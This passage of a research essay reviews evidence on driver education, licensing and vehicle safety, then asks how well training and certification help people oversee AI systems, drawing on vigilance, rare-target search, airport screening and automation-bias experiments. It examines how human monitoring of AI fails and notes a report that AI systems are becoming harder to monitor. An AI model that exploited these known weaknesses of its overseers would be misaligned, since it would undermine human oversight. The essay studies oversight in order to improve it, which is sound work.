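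These figures cannot show that the test is useless, because families chose whether their teenagers took it. According to WPR, 88% of eligible teenagers used the waiver. The other 12% may have included many whose parents had doubts about their driving. A 16-year-old in TMJ4's *DMV wants to make road test waiver program permanent for driver's education students* took the test because her family wanted a professional to confirm that she could drive. The Star Tribune's *Suspended road tests give teens easier route to licenses* reports that waiver applicants needed six months on a learner's permit without a violation. Teenagers with violations would have had to take the test, and including them would raise the tested group's crash rate even if the test did some good.

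Comparing Wisconsin's new drivers with those of earlier years would not solve the problem, because other things changed too. TMJ4 reports that when the state created the waiver, it also raised the required practice with parents from 30 to 50 hours, although one instructor said nobody checked the hours and most of his students drove only with him. The pandemic also changed how much people drove. In North Carolina, young drivers had 54% fewer crashes in the 16 weeks from March 1, 2020 than in the same weeks of 2019, according to a University of North Carolina brief.

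The effect of abolishing retests may also be too small to see in such data. In the year before the waiver, 71% of Wisconsin's teenagers passed the road test on their first attempt. If the other 29% had 8% more crashes than the rest, and practising for a retest would have removed all of that extra risk, then licensing them without that practice would raise crashes by only about 2%. The untested group had fewer crashes than the tested group, and the gap was far larger than 2%, so it probably comes mostly from who chose the waiver. This calculation leaves out any effect of the test on practice before the first attempt. Another UNC brief argues that families practise a great deal because the test is coming, so removing it could leave even good candidates with less experience.

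Researchers have learned little from differences between states. In *Examining the Driver Licensing System and Practices for Teen Drivers in NC*, Owens, Carter and colleagues (2026) searched for evaluations of online permit tests and of road tests run by third parties such as driving schools, but found none. When they compared fatal crash rates themselves, states that allowed third-party road tests had about 1.3 more fatal crashes per 10,000 licensed teenagers, but the gap shrank once they removed Kentucky, which had reported only 15 licensed 16-year-olds in 2023. Mississippi requires no road test at all and accepts a parent's sworn statement that the teenager has practised for 50 hours.

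Owens and colleagues conclude that any differences in safety are likely to be small, but such crude data could hide a worthwhile effect. *Safety Impacts of Graduated Driver Licensing Process Changes*, a shorter brief from the same centre (the UNC Highway Safety Research Center), says more cautiously that there is no scientific evidence for ranking approaches to testing. The effect of road tests on crashes is still largely unknown, even though millions of people have taken them.

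### Screening older drivers

Some countries test people again when they reach a certain age. Denmark introduced a cognitive test for older drivers renewing their licences, and Siren and Meng compared fatal accidents before and after the change. According to a summary of their study posted by Elder Advocates, the screening had no effect on the safety of older drivers. But more older people died while walking or cycling, with no such increase among younger people. Siren and Meng infer that some older people switched from driving to less protected ways of travelling. A before-and-after comparison cannot prove this, though the lack of an increase among younger people makes it less likely that the roads had become more dangerous for everyone.

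A later and larger Japanese study by Inada and colleagues was more favourable to screening. It found that cognitive tests were associated with fewer collisions among older drivers, but also with more injuries to older pedestrians and cyclists. In The Hospitalist, Siren objected that the study did not show that collisions fell because the test had removed unfit drivers. Capable people may also have stopped driving to avoid the test, which would reduce collisions too. Siren and Haustein, in *Driving licences and medical screening in old age*, reviewed the policies of EU countries and found no evidence that the benefits of age-based screening outweigh its disadvantages. Siren contributed to much of this criticism, so it is less independent than the number of publications might suggest. Still, the Danish and Japanese results both indicate that a study which counts only drivers' crashes can miss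 the harm to people who stop driving.

### Graduated licensing

Graduated licensing grants a licence in stages. Learners first drive with a supervisor, often for a minimum number of months or hours. Those who pass the road test may then drive alone, but at first not late at night or with several teenage passengers. They get a full licence once they have kept to these limits for long enough or reached a certain age. The stages are meant to let people gain experience where mistakes are less likely to kill anyone, much as a company might release an AI system in stages.

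The standard review of the evidence is *Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers* (2011), a Cochrane review by Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling. They examined 34 studies, most of which compared crashes before and after a place adopted graduated licensing. In the first year, crashes per 16-year-old fell by a median of about 15% (range 8% to 27%), and crashes that caused injuries fell by a median of about 21%. None of these results come from randomised trials, so other changes could have contributed to the reductions. But researchers found reductions in several countries and for many types of crash, and some reduction is to be expected because limits on night driving keep teenagers off the road at night.

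Stricter licensing systems seem to work better. Helman and colleagues describe a comparison of American states by Chen and colleagues. Fatal crashes involving 16-year-old drivers fell significantly, by 16% to 21%, only in states that combined a waiting period of at least three months, limits on night driving, and either passenger limits or 30 hours of supervised practice. NC Health News (2026) reports larger falls in North Carolina, which began graduated licensing in 1997, of 38% in crashes among 16-year-olds and 46% in fatal and serious injury crashes.

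North Carolina shortened its required practice period in 2021, and NC Health News reported that the crash rate for young drivers had since risen by 13%. This is weak evidence that looser rules lead to more crashes. The change came during the pandemic, when driving was far from normal, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from the law.

The benefit of graduated licensing for 16-year-olds may be partly offset by more fatal crashes among 18-year-olds. *Graduated driver licensing and fatal crashes involving 16- to 19-year-old drivers* (Masten, Foss and Marshall, 2011) compared American states with strong, weak and no graduated systems. Strong systems were associated with 26% fewer fatal crashes among 16-year-old drivers and 12% more among 18-year-olds. Because 18-year-olds are involved in more fatal crashes to begin with, a 12% increase can cancel much of a 26% fall. The study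 found no clear difference across ages 16 to 19 combined. Helman and colleagues describe a separate analysis of American and Canadian data in which fatality rates fell by 19% for 16-year-olds but showed no overall change at 17, 18 or 19.

One explanation for the increase is that teenagers who dislike the rules wait until they are 18, when the rules in most states no longer apply, and then start driving with little practice. The high crash rate among Ohioans who got their first licence at 18 fits this explanation. Another is that teenagers who follow the rules reach 18 with less experience of driving at night or with friends. Extending the rules to all new drivers would deal with the problem of teenagers waiting to avoid them, but might only postpone the problem of inexperience among those who follow them.

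Graduated licensing could reduce crashes by limiting exposure, by building skill, or by both. New drivers learn quickly. In an American study of 911 high-school students, described by Helman and colleagues, drivers had 3.2 collisions per 10,000 miles over their first 250 miles alone, and about 0.7 per 10,000 miles by the time they had driven 1,000 miles. If graduated licensing lets drivers do some of that learning under safer conditions, they should crash less even after the limits end.

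The evidence for this lasting benefit is thin. In Nova Scotia, 16- and 17-year-olds had about the same collision rate in the year after they got their full licence as similar drivers had before the system began. In North Carolina, the improvement persisted. Most of the well-documented benefit comes during the restricted stage, so it probably results mainly from keeping new drivers out of dangerous situations. The restrictions reduce harm, but they also prevent teenagers from making some journeys.

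### Safer vehicles and roads

Changes to the car can protect drivers without teaching them anything. When a car starts to skid, electronic stability control brakes individual wheels to bring it back in line with the driver's steering. This addresses the same danger as skid training but doesn't depend on the driver remembering a lesson. *Effects of Electronic Stability Control on Fatal Crash Risk* (Farmer, Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2010) compared versions of the same models with and without the system as standard equipment. Cars with it had about 33% fewer fatal crashes, including 49% fewer involving a single vehicle and 20% fewer involving several. Because the system was standard, careful drivers could not bias the result by buying it as an optional extra. The United States has required it on new cars since the 2012 model year.

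Automatic emergency braking uses cameras or radar to detect an obstacle ahead and brakes if the driver does not. Cicchino (2017), also of the Insurance Institute, compared the police-reported crashes of cars with and without the technology in *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems in reducing front-to-rear crash rates*. Cars with both a warning and automatic braking ran into the vehicle ahead about 50% less often, and cars with only a warning about 27% less often. A warning works only if the driver responds, which probably explains part of the difference.

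The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, in which carmakers pool data with the American government, published a much larger analysis in 2025. It covered 98 million vehicles and found that automatic braking reduced these crashes by 46% in cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and by 52% in those from 2021 to 2023. To adjust for how much the cars were driven in traffic, the analysts used the number of crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind, which automatic braking does little to prevent. Systems that detect pedestrians reduced crashes with pedestrians and cyclists by only about 9%.

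These percentages apply to particular kinds of crash. If a quarter of a driver's crashes involve running into the vehicle ahead, halving those crashes reduces the driver's total by about 12%. Rear-end crashes are also less deadly than the average crash, so automatic braking may prevent fewer deaths than stability control has.

The same approach applied to the whole road network is called "Safe System", and Sweden made an early version of it national policy in 1997. Its advocates assume that people will always make mistakes, and they ask designers to build roads on which a mistake does not kill anyone. At a crossroads with traffic lights, for example, a driver who misses a red light may hit another car side-on at full speed. At a roundabout the same driver has to slow down for the bend, and any collision is likely to be a glancing one. Retting, Persaud and colleagues (2001), in *Crash and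 injury reduction following installation of roundabouts in the United States*, studied 24 junctions converted to roundabouts and estimated that crashes fell by 38% and crashes with injuries by 76%. Engineers often rebuild junctions after an unusually bad year, when crashes would probably have fallen anyway, so the researchers used a statistical method that corrects for this.

Critics of this approach argue that people respond to safer cars by driving less carefully. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman claimed that American safety standards had saved car occupants, but more dangerous driving had cancelled the gain, partly by killing more pedestrians. In the strongest version of the theory, each person adjusts their driving to keep risk at a level they accept, so no safety device can reduce total harm for long.

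Taxi drivers provide some of the best evidence that people do adapt. In a Munich fleet, Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994) found that drivers of taxis with anti-lock brakes drove less cautiously than drivers of taxis without them, and had about as many accidents. Sagberg, Fosser and Sætermo (1997) observed taxis near Oslo and found that those with anti-lock brakes followed the car ahead more closely, but those with airbags did not. This makes sense because a driver can feel better brakes on every journey but doesn't notice an airbag until it inflates. Stability control also rarely activates in normal driving, which may be why drivers have not offset its benefit by taking more risks.

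The fleet results for stability control and automatic braking already include most of the effect of adaptation, because those studies count crashes among people who were free to drive less carefully. They could still miss some harm to pedestrians or other drivers. The strongest version of the theory is also hard to reconcile with long-term trends. Helman and colleagues report that road deaths in France, Australia and Canada fell from around 25 per 100,000 people in 1978 to under 10 in 2006. Better medical care and many other changes contributed, but deaths should not have fallen so far if people kept their risk constant.

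Devices and rules can also depend on each other, as they did with seat belts. In the decade before Britain required drivers and front-seat passengers to wear belts, publicity about their benefits left usage at about 35% to 40%. Usage rose to 90% to 95% almost as soon as the law took effect in January 1983, and it stayed there. Helman and colleagues suggest that years of publicity may have made the public more willing to obey the law, although other countries ran similar campaigns and had lower compliance. According to RoadSafe's *Where driver training and education can work*, devices that record how people drive can improve their driving if they come with feedback and incentives, but the improvement disappears when the monitoring stops.

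### How far the options can be ranked

| Measure | Estimated effect | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Driver education (DeKalb) | Between 2% fewer and 9% more students crashing | Randomised trial |
| Hazard perception test | 11% fewer first-year accidents, excluding low-speed ones | New drivers who qualified with and without the test; self-reported |
| Road test | Unknown | Waiver users chose to skip it |
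| Screening older drivers (Denmark) | No effect on older drivers' safety; more deaths among older people on foot or bicycles | Before and after |
| Graduated licensing | About 15% fewer crashes per 16-year-old in the first year | Mostly before and after, in several countries |
| Stability control | About 33% fewer fatal crashes | Same models with and without it |
| Automatic emergency braking | About 50% fewer crashes into the vehicle ahead | Cars with and without it |

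The results in this table can't be reliably ranked against each other. The figure for graduated licensing covers every 16-year-old, including those who do not drive, while the figure for stability control covers cars driven by people of all ages. The two figures also count different outcomes, since one includes crashes of every severity and the other only deaths. The best trial of a course is also more rigorous than any of the evidence for the alternatives, and more rigorous studies often find smaller effects.

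Differences in method probably can't explain the whole gap, though. An effect close to the size of those for vehicle technology would have been obvious in the DeKalb trial. The better-supported measures, such as stability control, roundabouts and limits on night driving, also work even when the driver is tired, overconfident or careless, while a course depends on the driver choosing to use what it taught. Hazard perception testing is a partial exception, and it suggests that teaching may help when it focuses on noticing danger and people have to demonstrate the skill.

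Researchers have rarely compared these options directly. One trial, *DRIVER*, would do so. Its protocol, *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training*, describes randomly assigning 999 learners in Pennsylvania to professional driving lessons, online hazard training or an unrelated safety course, then following them for six months after they get their licences. With 333 people in each group, crash counts could reveal only a very large difference between the lessons and the hazard training. No trial of this kind compares training with a change to the car, so the case for putting vehicle design before training rests on the size and consistency of results from separate studies.

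## Is supervising an AI system enough like driving for the comparison to hold?

Driving is a useful comparison for how training and credentials affect people, but a poor one for the work of overseeing AI. Drivers steer and brake continuously, while overseers mostly watch a system that is working properly. Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people are bad at this kind of watching. Airport security officers who check X-ray images of bags are a closer match, because they look for something rare and already face compulsory training, certification and regular tests.

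### What carries over from driving

Overseers, like drivers, can pass a test without doing the job well. Graduates of DeKalb County's long course did better than other students on a road test but did not crash less often. A quiz on automation bias resembles an overseer's daily work less than a road test resembles driving, so a good score gives even less reason to expect that the overseer will prevent harm.

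Training can also raise confidence more than skill, as skid training seems to have done for some young drivers. A certified overseer might trust a quick glance too much. Managers can become overconfident too. A hospital might buy a less reliable diagnostic tool because it assumes its trained radiologists will catch the mistakes.

A credential can then increase exposure to risk, as driver education did when it put teenagers on the road sooner. The invented overseer from earlier misses 8 of the 20 errors in every 1,000 outputs. Suppose that certification raises the detection rate from 60% to 66%, and the company responds by using the system for twice as many decisions. Its overseers would then miss about 14 of 40 errors, so more harm would get through even though each overseer had improved. It is a guess that companies would respond this way, and measuring only detection rates would not test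 it.

### What does not carry over

A driver who stops paying attention drifts out of the lane within seconds and has to correct it, but an inattentive overseer can approve outputs for hours, and nothing will go wrong until the system makes a serious mistake. This difference is smaller for a radiologist, who reads every scan, than for someone who watches a live feed and steps in only in an emergency.

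Drivers also learn about many of their mistakes from a horn, a scraped bumper or a near miss, but an AI error that an overseer misses may never be discovered. If a hiring system wrongly rejects a good applicant and the reviewer agrees, nobody finds out how well the applicant would have done the job.

A driver who looks can usually see the danger, but someone overseeing an AI system may not be able to. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Training can't enable an overseer to judge what the system does not show.

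Driving skill lasts because cars and roads change slowly. Someone who passed the test in 1995 can drive a new car today. An AI system may change monthly, and a new version can remove the errors overseers have learned to spot while adding others they have never seen. A certificate earned on the old version might even do harm if its holder keeps looking for the old errors.

Overseers are a more hopeful case than drivers because they are employees. An employer can measure their work every week and retrain or reassign them, while the police see only a tiny part of anyone's driving. Devices that record driving seem to improve it only while the monitoring lasts, but an employer can leave the monitoring on. Selection is also easier to justify. A hazard test that predicts crashes weakly is a poor reason to keep hundreds of safe drivers off the road, but an employer with many applicants for one post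 loses little by using a weak test.

### How attention declines

Two contributors to the seminar report by Langer and colleagues point out that many "new" problems of AI oversight are familiar from older research on automation. The study of sustained attention goes back to the Second World War, when British airborne radar operators searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review written with tank crews in mind, describes these operators as extensively trained and obviously motivated. They still missed more and more signals as a watch went on, and the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

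Mackworth built a clock with a single hand that moved one step every second and occasionally skipped a step. Volunteers watched it for up to two hours and reported each skip. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* reports that there were 12 skips every 20 minutes, so only about 1% of the movements were skips. Detection fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then declined more slowly. Later studies have found that at least half of the total decline in detection usually comes within the first 15 minutes.

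The decline matters more because many people start from a low level. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review by psychologists at Dalhousie University, plots the results of three early experiments. In two of them, observers caught about 70% of the signals at the start and little more than half by the end.

A half-hour break after the first 30 minutes restored performance fully, and telling people how well they were doing also helped. Warning them to expect more signals during a coming dangerous period made no difference. A phone call encouraging volunteers to try harder sharply improved performance, but the Dalhousie review treats the call as an interruption and reports that urging people to be attentive had no effect. A course that mainly tells overseers to stay alert is much like the warning that made no difference.

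Psychologists still disagree about why detection declines. Observers may lose sensitivity, or they may raise their threshold for reporting a signal. They may also stop looking for a while, which is hard to distinguish from the other explanations because it reduces both correct reports and false alarms. The answer matters for training because teaching observers to recognize signals better doesn't help when they aren't looking.

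Some evidence is more favourable. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes a 1981 experiment in which people practised for several hundred trials, until they spotted the target automatically, and their performance then did not decline during the session. Automatic detection probably requires targets that always look alike, which AI errors rarely do. In other experiments, people watched complicated displays for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed signals throughout. Someone checking long, varied AI-written reports may therefore tire less quickly than Mackworth's volunteers did.

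### Why people miss rare errors

Mackworth's signals lasted only a moment, whereas radiologists and programmers can usually look at an output for as long as they like. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same distinction between vigilance experiments and medical screening. But radiologists and programmers still tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, which is known as the prevalence effect.

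In an artificial baggage search described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found a similar effect in mammography, according to HealthManagement.org's *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. Mammogram readers missed 30% of the cancers that the researchers had slipped into their normal work, but only 12% of the same cancers in a session where cancer was common. The difficulty of the images can't explain this gap, because the images were the same, though a test session differs from ordinary work in other ways.

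Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to see what changes when targets become rare. People's threshold for reporting a target rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, which is a very large effect. Their sensitivity did not change reliably (0.13 standard deviations, interval −0.11 to 0.37). Novices and professionals did not differ significantly. The direction of the threshold shift is not in much doubt, but its true size may be smaller than 1.8, because effects were larger in small studies than in big ones and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked the necessary data.

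Raising the threshold can be perfectly sensible. If p is the share of outputs that are wrong, someone who wants to make as few mistakes as possible in total should reject an output only when the evidence is at least

(1 − p) / p

times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a correct one. When half the outputs are wrong, this ratio is 1. When 2% are wrong, it is 49. The invented overseer, whose sensitivity is 1.9, would catch about 83% of errors in the first case and about 14% in the second. The overseer has the same skill in both cases and is following the same rule. Testers in Anthropic's study refused a similar share of dangerous commands, though nothing shows that they did so for this reason.

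This rule treats a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad, which they seldom are. If a missed error is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, the overseer facing 2% errors should keep the threshold suited to a system that is wrong half the time. They would catch 83% of the errors but reject about 17% of the correct outputs. An overseer needs to know how many false alarms the employer will accept, which general training in how AI works cannot teach them.

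Feedback doesn't reliably solve the problem. Caruso and colleagues found that people's threshold for reporting a target shifted more when they learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people become even more reluctant to report something. In one experiment, researchers made volunteers more willing to report targets by falsely telling them they had missed some. Telling overseers the result of every check might therefore keep them attentive but make them too trusting of the AI.

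Searchers are most likely to miss the rarest kinds of target. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches by people playing an airport-screening game. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players have less at stake than professionals. Even so, an overseer who is good at catching an AI system's common mistakes may be much worse at catching an unusual one, which could easily be the most harmful.

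### Losing the practice needed to take over

People who watch a machine also gradually lose the skills they need when it fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), mostly about industrial plants. Engineers automate a job partly because they consider people unreliable, but people still have to do whatever the engineers could not automate. The operator has to notice failures and then take over. Taking over demands more skill than routine operation because something has already gone wrong, yet the operator has had less practice because the machine does the routine work.

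Bainbridge added that the first operators of an automated plant rely on skills they gained by running it by hand, but their successors never get that practice. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on training, because they give operators the least practice.

People who get a licence to drive a car with ordinary controls usually go on to practise for years, whereas overseers may stop practising the underlying task on the day they start overseeing. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece, gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by an AI system and gets worse at noticing what a contract has left out. It recommends regular practice without the AI.

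Studies of pilots support part of Bainbridge's argument. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand quite well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with tasks that required thinking, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. The study is small, but this result is worrying for AI oversight, which depends almost entirely on thinking.

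### Airport screeners

Airport screening has most of the features that separate AI oversight from driving.

| | Driver | AI overseer | Airport screener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main activity | Steers and brakes continuously | Checks outputs or waits for a problem | Checks a stream of images |
| How often danger appears | Minor hazards on most trips | Often rarely | Very rarely |
| Feedback on mistakes | Horns, near misses, damage | Often none | Mostly on planted images |
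| Pace of change | Slow | Can be monthly | New threats are hard to predict |
| Monitoring by an employer | Unusual | Possible | Routine at many airports |

Because real weapons are so rare, many airports use threat image projection, software that adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs to the images of passengers' bags. These planted threats are the equivalent of seeded errors in AI review. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that the planted threats give screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get. The airport also records the share that each screener catches. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports whose share falls below a minimum must take remedial training and pass an image test before they return to work. Few drivers are monitored and retested like this after they get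 their licence.

Screeners at the European airport in the study caught 88% of the planted threats, but they may do worse with real ones. Based on ratings of 600 of the images by 51 certified screeners, an estimated 34% of the airport's planted threats looked wrong. Some appeared to pass through another object, and others were in implausible places, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images showing loose items in a tray and 8% of those showing a bag. Screeners could therefore become good at spotting the software's mistakes instead of weapons.

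Screeners have done far worse in other tests. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% in undercover tests at American airports. Testers could also hide items on their bodies, so that figure is not directly comparable with the 88%, but it is still a reason not to treat a good score on planted images as proof of good security.

#### Training and new threats

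Practice improves this kind of search. In *Visual Skills in Airport-Security Screening* (McCarley, Kramer and colleagues, 2004), 16 young adults looked for knives in X-ray images of bags over several days. Each session had 300 bags, 60 of them with a knife, and the volunteers got feedback after every bag. Between the first and fourth sessions, their detection rate rose from 71% to 80%, while their false alarm rate stayed at about 4% to 5%.

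The volunteers had become more discerning, with a sensitivity of roughly 2.6 instead of 2.2. If errors were rare and the invented overseer improved by the same amount, from 1.9 to 2.3, while still trying to make as few mistakes as possible, they would catch about 29% of errors instead of 14%. This estimate assumes that practice with a knife in every fifth bag helps as much when targets are much rarer, which the experiment did not test.

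Eye-tracking showed that after practice the volunteers recognised the knife more often when they looked at it (89% of the time, up from 77%), but were no more likely to look at it. When the researchers switched to knives that looked different in the fifth session, the detection rate fell to 76%, so the volunteers kept a little over half of their improvement. An overseer could face a similar switch when an AI system is replaced by a new version. The switch in this experiment was mild because the targets were still knives.

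Training people to recognise harmless items might avoid some of this loss. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training* describes four experiments in which novices learned 14 categories of permitted item and could then search bags effectively. AI overseers could also study what correct outputs look like. This may work less well for them because, although a gun doesn't look much like a permitted item such as a hairdryer, a false statement from a language model can look exactly like a true one.

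*Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* cites several studies which indicate that screeners need both initial and recurrent computer-based training to reach and maintain high detection, and international regulations require both. But certification is compulsory, so European airports have no uncertified screeners to compare with certified ones. The studies support practice on realistic images much more directly than they support certification.

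#### Aptitude and planted threats

Performance in X-ray screening correlates with certain visual abilities, and many European airports test applicants for them before hiring, according to *Traditional Visual Search vs. X-Ray Image Inspection in Students and Professionals*. Any advantage that professionals have over students could therefore come from selection as well as from training and experience. Employers of AI overseers could also test applicants, but they would probably need a different test, since visual ability is unlikely to matter much for tasks such as checking legal summaries.

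Planted threats might improve detection directly by making threats seem more common. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a study in which newly trained American screeners checked five sets of bags. Threats were common in the fourth set and rare in the others. The screeners did better in the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth.

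Some of that improvement may come with more false alarms. Wolfe and colleagues, who also ran the study of new screeners, had earlier tried seven remedies for the prevalence effect, including making people search in pairs and forcing them to slow down. Only bursts of common targets with feedback increased detection, and they also increased false alarms. Similarly, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases among the images did not improve sensitivity over having two people check each case. We would expect this from Caruso and colleagues' analysis, because rarity mainly changes the threshold. Planted threats may still be worthwhile where a false alarm only means a second look at a bag.

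### Airline pilots in simulators

Airline pilots supervise an autopilot and have to be ready for emergencies that most of them will never meet. They therefore rehearse these emergencies in simulators, where they can practise an engine failure on take-off many times without danger, and they must pass regular checks to keep flying. The simulator sessions give them some of the practice that Bainbridge thought automation would take away.

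The checks are predictable, which is a weakness. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, tested 18 airline pilots on three emergencies from their standard training. The pilots responded appropriately and much alike when the emergencies were presented in the familiar way, but less appropriately and with wide variation when the same emergencies came unexpectedly. They had practised responding to emergencies but had little practice in recognising them. A certification exam in which AI overseers have to find the errors in 20 outputs would have the same weakness, because the candidates would know that there were errors to find.

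## Does training make people better at catching AI errors?

Some training helps, at least in the laboratory. The best evidence supports letting people experience a system's failures before they depend on it, though the benefit seems limited to the kinds of failure they have seen. Warnings that AI makes mistakes have worked in some experiments and not in others. It is unclear whether general AI literacy courses help, because two recent trials of doctors who had taken such a course included no untrained doctors for comparison.

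### Explaining automation bias

In the 1990s, psychologists used simulated cockpits to test whether training reduces automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that teaching people about the bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. The details come from *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on what is evidently the same experiment.

In the experiment, 144 students, working alone or in pairs, kept a simulated aircraft on course and pressed buttons when it passed points on a map or when a gauge entered its red zone. An automated aid announced these events and gave instructions for responding. It missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid was imperfect and that the map and gauges were always right, so they could spot a wrong instruction by glancing at the screen.

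All the students had five minutes of practice and one of three spoken briefings. One group heard that they could check the aid's instructions, and a second heard that they must. A third group also heard an explanation of omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Students in the third group followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 in the first group and 3.31 in the second. Telling students that they must check made no reliable difference by itself. Adding the word "Verify" to each on-screen instruction did not help either, nor did having a partner.

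Students missed an average of about 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, regardless of what they had learned. People can check a wrong instruction when it appears, but they have to keep watching to notice an unannounced event. Researchers after Mackworth found that urging people to stay attentive does little, so it isn't surprising that a briefing didn't help here.

Even the best group followed 43% of the wrong instructions, although the right answer was on the same screen. Skitka doesn't report how often students ignored correct instructions, so some of the improvement could come from a general distrust of the aid.

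### Experiencing failures

People may take a failure more seriously if it has happened to them. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested this with 24 engineering students who supervised a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid sounded an alarm and diagnosed the fault.

The students spent a four-hour session learning to find faults by hand. In a second session they learned to use the aid and were all told that it might fail and that they should cross-check it. For half the students, the aid then missed two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenter gave them feedback on their own fault detection after each 20-minute unit. For the other half, the aid worked perfectly throughout training.

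The 100-minute test included 14 faults. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last. At the first miss, 80% of the students who had only heard about failures overlooked the fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures in training. At the second miss, the figures were 22% and 18%. The first group had apparently learned from one failure during the test what the second group had learned in training. This kind of training is therefore most valuable when the first failure could be a disaster.

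The training did not help students catch the misdiagnosis, which 74% of them accepted, with almost no difference between the groups. Those who had experienced missed alarms had learned to distrust the aid's alarms but not its diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, in which people who met false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not monitor the system more closely when the aid gave no alarm. By the same logic, programmers who practise on an AI agent's faulty code may get better at spotting bad code but not at noticing when the agent has skipped a step.

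These percentages are rough because each group had only about a dozen students. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) reports a larger experiment with a similar simulation. Its 88 engineering students had practised for about four hours and passed a test of finding faults by hand. All were warned to cross-check the aid. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis of the session was wrong.

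The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before making another mistake. Of the 44 students who had seen it fail earlier, 2 accepted that wrong diagnosis (4.5%), compared with 9 of the 44 who had not (20.4%). In the two-hour sessions, students who had seen the early failure looked at 97% of the information they needed to check each diagnosis, compared with 92% for the others. They kept checking this thoroughly until the end and didn't take detectably longer than the others.

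Of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, five had looked at all the information they needed to reject it. Four of them seem not to have taken in what they saw. An employer who logged only whether overseers opened the right screens would have counted all five as careful.

A 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This is fair if "prevented" means eliminated, since in each of these experiments some trained people still made errors. But the two spacecraft experiments, both of which Manzey worked on, suggest that the right experience can reduce the bias considerably.

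### Warning people about AI errors

A warning is the quickest form of training, since it takes a few seconds to read. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested warnings in three experiments. Participants played doctors deciding whether tissue samples showed an invented disease, based on whether most of the cells were dark or light. Everyone first practised with feedback until they could do the task.

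An AI system then suggested a label for each of 60 samples and got 10 wrong (16.7%). All 10 errors were on samples with the same 60/40 mix of colours, which was harder to judge than the others but still visible to anyone who looked carefully.

The first experiment involved 175 university students. They followed 13% of the AI's wrong recommendations if they had read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong, 20% if they had read that 80% were correct, and 29% if they had read nothing about its accuracy. The difference between the first two groups was not statistically significant, although Vicente and Matute conclude that it is better to state the error rate than the accuracy rate. The only clear difference was between the students who read the error rate and those who read nothing, and it appeared only in the second half of the task, as the uninformed students came to trust the AI more.

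Those uninformed students later estimated that the AI had been wrong 22% of the time, which was closer to the true rate than either other group's estimate. They knew roughly how often the AI made mistakes and still followed many of those mistakes. A course that only teaches people that AI is fallible may therefore teach them something they can work out for themselves.

The second experiment used a more general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. Among 198 people recruited online, those who read it followed 17% of the wrong recommendations, while those who read only that AI can help reduce human error followed about 30%. The third experiment repeated this comparison within a larger study of 243 people. Warned participants followed 32% of the wrong recommendations and unwarned participants 35%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Pooling the two experiments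 gives about 24% with the warning and 32% without it, so a modest benefit is the best guess.

The third experiment also included 78 people who read the warning but worked without the AI. They got 4% of the same samples wrong, so the warning removed only about a tenth of the extra errors the AI had caused. Across all 60 samples, they made about half as many mistakes as the AI-assisted groups, and did worse only on the mirror-image mix of colours, which the AI always labelled correctly.

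### AI literacy courses

AI literacy courses usually cover how the systems work, what they can do and where they go wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends this kind of education to reduce overreliance but does not test it. The most relevant trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 participating doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate AI output critically.

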